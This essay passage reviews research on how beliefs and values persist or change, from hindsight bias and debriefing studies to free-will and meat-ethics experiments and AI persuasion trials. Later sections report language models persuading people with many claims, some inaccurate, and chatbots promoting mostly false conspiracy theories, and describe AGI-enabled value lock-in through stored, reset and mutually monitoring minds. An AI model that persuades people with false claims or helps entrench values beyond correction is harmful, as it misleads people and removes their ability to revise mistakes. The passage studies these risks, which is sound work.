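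Later research supports the general effect, known as hindsight bias, better than it supports the original experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average standardised difference of 0.39, so the average person who knew an outcome gave it a higher probability than about 65% of those who didn't. Effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size on a different scale.

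Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant effect in the planned analysis, and an exploratory analysis of the pooled data found an effect of only 0.12. The bias is probably real but modest, and its size depends on the materials. A ten-point error about an obscure war is also very different from being unable to recover a moral outlook.

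### Corrections that only partly work

People often fail to discard a belief even after a trustworthy person has told them it is false, though this ought to be easier than ignoring something that might be true, as people try to do in hindsight experiments. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates a novel task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had decided this at random before she started. Many participants went on believing they were good or bad at the task. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also went on believing this about the participants.

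Participants generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves when the researchers used a fuller explanation that also described how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to undo the effects of a bad argument, but the researchers could prove that the scores were meaningless. Nobody can offer comparable proof to a committee that has been persuaded by a bad argument about future generations.

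In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) found a similar pattern in memory. Students watched a 45-second video of a theft and then answered questions, some of which contained false details, such as "the woman in the red jacket" when her jacket was grey. About a week after an ordinary debriefing, some participants still gave the false details. In a second study, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the debriefing named the false details and explained how such errors arise.

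Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for the lingering effect of retracted information. For example, someone who hears that a colleague resigned over missing money may still hesitate to lend the colleague money after learning that none was missing. According to research reviewed by Greenspan and Loftus, corrections usually reduce such effects without removing them. Corrections work better when they are repeated and give another explanation to replace the false one. Warnings generally work better before the misinformation than after it. Real political misinformation is harder to correct than material invented for an experiment.

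People can also stop believing something while part of its effect remains. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which interviewers led people to "remember" a childhood balloon ride that never happened. Once they learned the truth, more than half of those with the false memory gave it up, but another 38% kept the images while no longer believing in the ride. One said that his father must be right, but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

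Feelings can persist in the same way. In *Affective Perseverance* (Sherman and Kim, 2002), participants learned pleasant or unpleasant English meanings for Chinese characters, then found out that the meanings were wrong. They still tended to like or dislike the characters based on those meanings. A lingering like or dislike is closer to a change of values than a wrong estimate about a war is. Similarly, a woman could find the flaw in an argument against caring about future generations and still care about them less than before.

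Courts rely on people's ability to set information aside. When a jury hears evidence that the law excludes, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it, and *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeals courts repeatedly accept this as enough protection for the defendant. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate its influence. Jurors can sometimes ignore dull evidence but find unusual evidence much harder to put aside, which suggests that an argument that overturns someone's values would also be hard to put aside.

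The jury studies may partly measure jurors' willingness to disregard evidence, as well as their ability to do so. A confession can be inadmissible because of how the police obtained it and still be true, so a juror who wants the right verdict may use it on purpose. Similarly, a convert could promise to deliberate as though she had never read an essay, then break the promise because she believes the essay showed her something true.

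### Arguing for an opinion you never had

Whether people will want to give up a new view depends partly on how easily they adopt it as their own. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied this with a deceptive questionnaire in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals. One proposal was to return control of schools from local authorities to the state. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, but the software had secretly moved two of those answers to the opposite side of the scale. Someone who had agreed with state control might now see her answer marked as disagreement.

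Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they corrected only half of the altered ones. Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to explain it. The second group gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed, which psychologists call confabulation. Participants rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week later, and both times their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

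During that week, a participant who had changed her mind had no wish to change it back, because she thought she had held the new view all along. She had supplied the argument for it herself. A committee member who has to write a summary defending an AI system's conclusion may likewise persuade herself while writing it. A large replication of an older experiment makes this more plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees moved towards that view. Students who could choose whether to write the essay changed no more than those told to write it, which casts doubt on the usual theory of why this happens.

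The Lund result is weaker evidence about deep commitments. Someone who cares about equal education could support either local or state control of schools, so she could change her mind about that proposal without changing her underlying values. Participants also had no reason to doubt the false record. Strandberg and colleagues told them the truth only after the last rating, so the experiment can't show how many would have kept the new opinion after learning where it came from. An accurate record of their original answers would at least have shown them that something had changed.

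### People who change back

People reverse deep commitments in ordinary life. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, about a third of American adults no longer have the religious identity they were raised in. Many had learned as part of their faith how to judge challenges to it, including which books to trust and why doubt was dangerous, and they left anyway. The figures show that people can abandon a set of values even when it includes defences against challenge. They don't show how often people recover from a mistake, because they also count people who moved from one religion to another and any who lost a faith they should have kept.

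The best-known evidence that people can't be argued out of such beliefs comes from small sects, and it now looks much weaker. In 1954 Dorothy Martin announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Three psychologists who had infiltrated the group reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that its members became more convinced after the date passed and began to seek converts. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. The group had sought converts before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and her followers dispersed. The researchers had also interfered heavily, even inventing psychic messages.

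Kelly's companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the wider claim that religious groups generally survive such failures. Surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones, which makes survival look more common than it is. An influential 1985 review cited five groups as survivors. According to Kelly, two had collapsed immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody could verify what became of a fourth.

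In AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'*, Poulomi Saha, who teaches critical theory at Berkeley, accuses Kelly of using evidence selectively and of dismissing the fact that members went on believing in UFOs. Kelly does report that some of them stayed in the same circles of UFO believers. If both are right, Martin's followers gave up their belief in the predicted flood but kept much of the outlook that had made it believable, including some of their standards.

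The flood was also predicted for a particular day. A moral conversion seldom involves a prediction that can fail so publicly, so the convert has fewer occasions to notice a mistake. Scientists have such occasions and respond to them, though not fully. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021) followed researchers before and after four large projects that repeated well-known experiments. The researchers changed their opinions about as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have according to a Bayesian model.

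Reversals in politics often seem to depend on outsiders. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that other societies were richer and happier. People who leave a religion also usually have neighbours who don't believe in it, or at least access to a library. Most recorded cases of people changing back therefore come from situations where the idea had not reached everyone.

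### How much of this applies to fundamental values

The experiments on hindsight, debriefing and juries are about facts, and the Lund experiment is about opinions on policy. Their effects lasted from minutes to about a week. The error could be measured in all of them because somebody outside the experiment knew the right answer or the participant's original one, but nobody has that knowledge when a person becomes an egoist.

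Fundamental values may be harder to restore, because someone who learns that her test score was random has no reason to defend it, while a convert has new standards that support her new values. But the participants also had little invested in their original opinions. A woman's concern for strangers is part of her friendships, her work and what she is ashamed of, and these can pull her back towards it for years after an argument has weakened it. Strandberg and colleagues cite long-term research in which people's party loyalties held steady over almost four decades. Such stability protects people from being converted, but if a conversion succeeds, the new loyalty may be equally stable.

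The findings give good reason to doubt one safeguard, a promise to read an argument and then judge as if one had not read it. People are bad at this even when the subject is an obscure war and they are trying to cooperate. The evidence about whether mistaken values would persist is much weaker. Because people do leave sects and churches, most conversions are unlikely to be permanent in an open society over decades, though a conversion by an argument that nobody can refute might be an exception.

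### When nobody is left to object

Changed deliberators might not allow those decades. They would see a return to the old values as a relapse and want to prevent it. Past rulers who felt this way had to rely on human successors and soldiers, who could change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove this dependence.

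The essay defines values as locked in globally when many different values might have prevailed before some date, but after it all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that had reflected for ages, which the essay presents as a drawback. That distinction is also the main problem when a change of values is mistaken, because the people who changed may sincerely think they reached their new values through long reflection.

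Preserving the values would be the easy part. The people in charge could store whole minds that hold them, either copies of human brains or AI systems that have studied exactly what their creators meant, and consult these minds about new situations. Keeping several copies would prevent hardware faults from gradually corrupting them. If each of three copies of a piece of data has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, a majority vote goes wrong about three times in a million, and with five copies about once in a hundred million. Copies in different places would also survive local disasters.

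Acting on the values for a long time is harder, because systems' values might drift as they learn about the world. The essay suggests restarting a stored mind from its original state for each important decision and giving it only the information it needs. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Systems that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more and raise an alarm if a supervised system adopted a view that its supervisors found unacceptable.

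These precautions resemble the tests Nora might apply to the egoist novel, but they protect whatever values an institution starts with. For example, a committee whose members have all read the novel might store egoist minds as its judges. If one judge later read a book about refugees and began to care about strangers, the others would report that it had drifted, and the institution would reset it. The same precautions would have protected the committee's altruism if its members had taken them before reading the novel.

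An institution that was worried enough could avoid the difficulty by never exposing its systems to arguments that might change them. The essay notes that even values that would prove incoherent on reflection could remain stable this way, "simply by preventing philosophical progress". If some moral truth attracts everyone who reflects enough, institutions that keep doing philosophy might all converge on it, and only those that refuse would be stuck with the values they have. The essay expresses the hope that few would refuse, but an idea that persuades people that further reflection is dangerous would also persuade them to refuse it.

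AGI could also remove the causes that ended earlier attempts at permanent rule. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die, and according to Caplan the change of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but AI systems need not die. Rulers have also fallen when their soldiers deserted them, which loyal machines would not do. Ageing may matter less than one would expect, however. Anders Sandberg, a researcher the essay cites, estimates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

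The authors claim only that this would be feasible, not that people would probably do it. They also assume that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years unless it met aliens, and they are more confident about millions of years on Earth.

Lock-in changes how much comfort people can take from slow correction. Let *c* be the yearly chance that a society corrects a mistaken value, and *l* the yearly chance that it makes the value permanent. If both are small and constant, the chance that correction comes first is

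*c* / (*c* + *l*).

Suppose that people would correct the mistake after 300 years on average, just as they eventually gave up many cruel customs. The chance of correction is about 91% if lock-in would take 3,000 years on average, but about 9% if it would take 30 years. AI systems that sped up moral reflection and lock-in equally would leave these odds unchanged. They would improve the odds only if they sped up reflection more than lock-in and people were still willing to listen.

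Lock-in can also happen gradually, with no recognisable date. *AGI and Lock-in* describes rulers who first secure a few decades of stability, perhaps only to survive a period of very rapid change, and later extend it to centuries as their methods improve and they become surer of their values. People could begin a long reflection with the same steps, since they too would need stable conditions. Someone who still held the old values might see no reason to object to the first few decades, and by the time the arrangement was plainly permanent, she might have read the argument and changed her values too.

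## What unsettling discoveries have done to people's conduct

People often don't live by the unsettling ideas they accept, but the worry about irreversible change depends on the assumption that they do. Well before AI systems wrote philosophy, people heard that free will is an illusion, that nobody has a lasting self and that morality is a by-product of evolution. Researchers have measured how some of these ideas affected the people who encountered them.

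### Reading that free will is an illusion

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested whether people behave worse once they doubt free will. Thirty students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick, either one that argued against free will or one that didn't mention it. They then did arithmetic on a computer that, supposedly because of a fault, showed each answer unless they pressed a key in time. Those who had read the case against free will let more answers appear. In a second experiment, about 120 students thought about a series of statements, then marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those whose statements denied free will took more money.

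Vohs and Schooler warned that disbelief in free will might "provide the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes". Other researchers soon reported that reading arguments against free will made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful, but also less keen on retribution. Then attempts to repeat the results began to fail. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists who repeated published studies, found no effect on cheating. Another team suspected that the text had been too hard to follow and the measure of belief too unreliable, so they tested 621 people with either the old materials or improved ones and found that the improvements made no difference.

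*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average, or 0.18 compared with neutral reading. With an effect of 0.29, about 61% of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average reader of the arguments did. The change was larger if participants had to summarise the argument straight away, and it had partly faded by the end of the session.

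The evidence that conduct changed was much weaker. The average effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.33, but it came mostly from small experiments. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so this suggests that many results showing little or no effect went unpublished. Correcting for these missing results reduced the estimate to zero. For cheating alone, eight experiments gave an average effect of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.91, which is compatible with anything from slightly less cheating to much more.

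The experiments were also too small to rule out a modest effect. Genschow and colleagues cite research in which interventions changed behaviour only about half as much as they changed intentions. If the same ratio holds here, a shift of 0.29 in belief would produce a shift of about 0.15 in conduct. An experiment would need around 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that, but the average group had fewer than 100.

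### Smilansky's case for keeping the illusion

The philosopher Saul Smilansky argued in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000) that people are better off not absorbing the truth about free will. He thinks nobody has the kind of freedom most people believe in, because our choices come from characters we did not ultimately create. He still accepts everyday distinctions, such as blaming a man who steals for fun more than one forced to steal at gunpoint. But he thinks even the man who steals for fun was ultimately unlucky to become that kind of person.

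Smilansky fears that if people took this to heart, they might care less about protecting the innocent from punishment, since they would think that the guilty don't ultimately deserve it either. They might also lose their pride in what they have achieved, and someone tempted to do wrong could excuse herself in advance as the inevitable product of her past. People already have the illusion, and he proposes only to leave it in place.

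Smilansky argues for shielding people from an idea he believes is both dangerous and true. Dai worried mainly about arguments that persuade people of mistakes. A better way of detecting mistakes would help with those arguments, but not with Smilansky's problem. Other philosophers, including Derk Pereboom, expect disbelief in free will to do good by making people less vengeful. The experiments give neither side much support. The effect on punishment was −0.15, in the direction Pereboom expects, but it was not statistically significant.

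Smilansky could fairly reply that nobody has tested his prediction. He was writing about people who thoroughly accept that they lack free will, and the participants only doubted it slightly more than usual for part of an hour. The experiments are better evidence about the effects of magazine articles that question free will. Genschow and colleagues conclude that such articles may affect society less than people had assumed, but leave open what repeated exposure might do. They also note that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour retributive punishment more. This may mean that long-held beliefs about free will affect conduct, or that both attitudes come from something else, such as a conservative outlook.

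### A self that isn't there

Derek Parfit described a much larger change in himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person's identity over time consists only in connections between physical and mental states. On his view, there may be no further truth about whether Maria survives copying. Parfit found this liberating and consoling. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, but after he changed his mind, he wrote, "I now live in the open air". He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people, and his death seemed less bad.

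Parfit thought some of the old belief remained. He expected his intuitions to keep resisting the new view, and compared this to feeling afraid at a skyscraper window while knowing that one is safe.

Buddhist philosophers have long taught that there is no lasting self, and that someone who understands this will fear death less and care more for others. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) with Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. They first asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans' answers averaged 78.7 and the monastics' 6.1. Every monastic answered 0 for five years. Among the monastics, 95% said they coped with the prospect of death by remembering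 that no self stays the same.

The researchers then gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about their fears of dying. Four items, scored from 1 to 7, concerned the destruction of the self. The monastics averaged 5.74 on these items, while the other groups' averages ranged from 3.04, for lay Tibetans, to 3.63. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer, gave an average of 2.23. The monastics did not fear death more overall, only the destruction of the self, which is the fear that the doctrine is supposed to remove.

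Participants also imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could take it themselves or give it to a stranger, who might gain much more time from it. Among the monastics, 72% would have kept the medicine even if it gave the stranger more than five extra years, compared with between 26% and 34% among Hindus and Americans.

Nobody assigned the monastics to monasteries at random, so the doctrine may not have caused these results. People who dread annihilation may be more likely to become monks and nuns, or the monastics may have been more honest about the medicine. Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel its presence whenever they remember their own past. Buddhist philosophers similarly say that reflection can remove a philosophical belief in the self but that only prolonged meditation can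 remove the instinctive one, and none of the participants were long-term meditators. If this is right, years of study can change what people sincerely assert while barely changing their underlying attitudes. But the results were also the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, which is a reason for caution in forecasting how a discovery about the self will affect a committee.

### Where moral beliefs come from

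The woman who learned that she had joined a cause to impress a friend gave it up. Evolutionary debunking arguments extend this sort of self-knowledge to all of morality. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain them with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you have lost your justification for it. Debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Their premises are that selection shaped our values and that it does not track moral truth.

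Sharon Street (2006) aimed her version of the argument at moral realists. If selection had nothing to do with independent moral facts, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to match them. Realists could reply that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral facts, but a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Joyce (2006) argued that the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped people cooperate. Since this explains our moral beliefs without assuming moral facts, he concluded that the beliefs are unjustified.

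Neither Street nor Joyce took the evolutionary origin of our moral attitudes as a reason to stop keeping promises. Street concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so it doesn't matter that evolution shaped them. Joyce had already suggested that people who stop believing in moral facts might keep morality as a useful fiction. So someone can accept that her values came from evolution, revise her theory of what morality is, and still behave as before.

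Evolutionary arguments against particular values are more likely to affect what people do than arguments against all values. An argument that discredited every value equally would give no guidance, but people can still act on the values that a narrower argument leaves intact. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Other philosophers use similar arguments against retribution, or against favouring our own species. If a deliberator decided that her special concern for human beings was an evolutionary leftover and her concern about suffering was not, she would have a reason to change her vote.

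Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments create problems for anyone deciding which values to give an AI system. They imagine an engineer with misleading evidence that human values are deeply and incurably mistaken. She can hardly justify building her own values into a system. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, doesn't solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement.

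Dale and Saad consider sweeping debunking arguments the least plausible kind. But an AI system might change its values in response to one even if it was unsound, so they see these arguments as good test cases. A system that such an argument could misalign would probably be vulnerable to other forms of misalignment too, and the same might be true of a human committee.

### A theory that nobody can believe

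According to the error theory, every judgement that something is right, wrong or supported by reasons is false, because nothing has such properties. Bart Streumer defends the theory in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), but thinks that neither he nor anyone else can believe it.

Streumer applies the error theory to reasons for belief as well as reasons for action, so it implies that there is no reason to believe the theory itself. Anyone who understands the theory well enough knows this, and Streumer claims that people can't believe something while thinking that there is no reason to believe it. For example, it would be hard to sincerely believe that it is raining while also believing that you have no reason to think so. He allows that people can come close to believing the theory by believing different parts of it at different times.

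If Streumer is right, some discoveries are harmless because nobody can believe them. A superintelligence could prove the error theory, and people who read the proof would still think that torture is wrong. One could dispute his claim that people cannot believe something they think they have no reason to believe. A gambler may be convinced that her number is due while admitting that she has no reason to think so. Streumer could answer that she must think she has some reason.

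The protection would be narrow in any case. People can believe a theory that rejects only moral facts, as Joyce's does, because it leaves reasons for belief intact. They can also believe that evolution has discredited one particular value. It isn't very reassuring, either, that people could believe the error theory in parts. A committee member might trust her reasons for belief all year but stop believing in duties to future generations on the day of the vote.

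### Students who read about meat

Moral arguments sometimes change what people do. Eric Schwitzgebel was sceptical about this because earlier research had found that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors. Philosophers were more likely than their colleagues to say that eating meat is bad, but reported eating about as much of it. For the experiment in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel predicted that ethics classes would have no detectable effect on what students bought, while his co-authors Cokelet and Singer predicted a substantial one.

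The experiment included 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. One group read a ten-page essay in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film. The other group did the same with an essay about giving to charity. The researchers later obtained receipts for 13,642 food purchases by 495 of the students.

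Before the class, 52% of larger purchases contained meat, both among students who would go on to read about meat and among the others. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% for those who had done the reading and stayed at 52% for the rest. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Many students had cut back a little, but only one in the records appeared to have become a vegetarian. A separate test, in which students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no difference, but only a third of them used the vouchers.

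In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students. They had receipts for only 113 of them, whom they compared with 226 students who had not taken the courses. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases, and did not change in the comparison group. It fell from 30% to 21% in the half of the classes that watched film of factory farms, and from 30% to 25%, a barely significant decline, in classes that only read and talked. Whether the teaching assistant was a vegetarian made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned to follow purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the dining halls.

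The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from an economics course at another Californian college. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, followed 213 students, about half of whom had heard a 50-minute talk on meat, climate change and health. Over three years, the probability that a meal contained meat fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group, from about 59%, with no sign of reversal. This is hard to reconcile with Schwitzgebel and colleagues' description of the first year's results, in which meat purchases had drifted back to about their old level by the end of that year. The later analysis adjusts for each student's own habits and for the date, which may explain part of the difference.

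People can make a lasting change to their diet without changing their values. Students at the talk heard that meat harms the climate and that eating less of it could be good for them, but nothing about the moral status of animals. Most presumably already cared about the climate and their own well-being, so in the simple model of a deliberator, the talk may have changed only their beliefs, *B*. Rachels's essay also relies on a premise that nearly all its readers accept, that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong. None of these studies gave people an argument against the standards they used to judge it.

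### Opinions move more easily than lunches

In the Riverside experiments, students' opinions changed more than their purchases. After the first, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. In the second, agreement rose from 37% to 54%. Opinions also predicted purchases poorly, with a correlation of only −0.13 between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found an even wider gap in three randomised trials of a 20-minute film. The film changed viewers' intentions a great deal, but not what they ate.

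This gap is reassuring about private life, where taste, price, habit and friends can keep a student's opinion from changing what she eats for lunch. They don't keep a committee member from voting according to her opinion about what to do with distant galaxies, since she only has to say what she thinks and AI systems will carry out the decision. For such a committee, the 14-point difference in opinion after one class is probably a better guide than the seven-point fall in meat purchases.

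The experiments can't show whether good arguments move people more than bad ones, because nobody gave the students an equally skilful essay for a terrible conclusion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that Americans should eat less from factory farms, so they knew how good arguments ought to change students' behavior. They also couldn't tell how much of the effect came from reasoning rather than from disgust or the example of classmates. In the second experiment, students could pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

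Arguments can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In his essay on charity, Singer condemns spending on luxuries, yet students who read it were less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had read about meat. Singer's readers may have resented the criticism or better understood how much they would have to give up.

### Familiar ideas

Every idea in these studies was old when the participants met it. Buddhists have denied the self for more than two thousand years, and their monasteries teach students to live with the doctrine as well as defend it. Doubts about free will are common in popular science. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that most of their students had already heard arguments for vegetarianism. People who meet such an idea can usually find someone who has believed it for years and still lives an ordinary life. They can also find the standard objections, and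 may have accepted one long ago.

If an AI system had made an unsettling discovery last week, its first readers would have no examples of how other people had lived with it, and any objections would be days old and possibly written by the same system. They might dismiss the discovery for that reason, as people dismiss most strange moral arguments, or they might give it more weight because they had no answer ready. No study has tested which would happen, because researchers have only had discoveries that people made slowly to study.

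## How far AI-written arguments move people

AI systems can write a new argument for almost any conclusion in seconds, and researchers have tested on a large scale how people respond. Most of the experiments are about politics or matters of fact, and fewer are about moral judgements, which are closer to what a deliberator has at stake.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. On average across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. Conversations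 moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

The researchers then studied what made a model persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Later-stage training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. In a modest version of the search that worried Dai, they also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick the best of 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one.

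Models told to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, the most of any instruction, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and background added less than half a point. Arguments with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim.

Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. About 81% of all the claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

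The experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters also suggest that how much a persuader says matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted about 37 checkable claims in each AI conversation. When they held an AI system to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied.

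AI systems may have less of an advantage with philosophical arguments, because these usually contain fewer checkable facts than arguments about housing or immigration. But some philosophical arguments depend on many facts. Metzinger's machine, for example, argues from a survey of all the suffering on Earth, and no reader could check more than a tiny part of it.

Most of the effect wears off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments kept 36% to 42% of the original shift. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their own participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test with real money, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.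 Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Arguing for false conclusions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. This gives some reason to hope that chatbots, if they persuade people by giving them facts, do better when their conclusion is true. But the study couldn't test this, because its chatbot argued only against the theories.

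*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against a theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for one. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, with similar effects on belief.

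Nora could test the egoist novel by asking whether the same method could have produced the opposite view. In this study, the chatbot persuaded people about equally well in either direction, so being persuaded was very little evidence of whether a theory was true. Very large changes of mind were stronger evidence. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward its position, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If true and false conclusions had been equally common, a shift that large would have meant about a 70% chance that the chatbot's conclusion was true.

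People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, probably because its claims matched something they already half believed.

However, the effect was easy to undo. In a second conversation, the chatbot rebutted each false claim it had made, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This fits Greenspan and Loftus's finding that corrections work best when they identify the false details. It helped that the correction was immediate and that somebody could tell which claims were false.

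An instruction to use only accurate claims also helped, cutting the rise in belief to 4.6 points while leaving arguments against the theories about as effective as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These safeguards work against conspiracy theories because promoting them usually requires false claims, but they would not work against the egoist novel, which contains no falsehoods.

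AI can also supply objections to ideas that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that chatbots weakened belief in theories about very recent events, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, before much evidence against the theories existed. People who had talked to the chatbot about that attempt were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second one. The first readers of an unsettling discovery might therefore get good objections quickly, at least if they asked a system that had not written the argument for it.

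### Moral judgements

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In the study, 124 people first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

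In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone brings a larger benefit. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either theory. Let *a* be the share of these poorly justified harms that a person rejects, and *b* the share of beneficial harms that she rejects. The standard method gives her a utilitarian score *U* and a deontological score *D*:

*U* = *a* − *b* and *D* = *b* / (1 − *U*).

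Someone who rejects nine of the ten poorly justified harms and five of the ten beneficial ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

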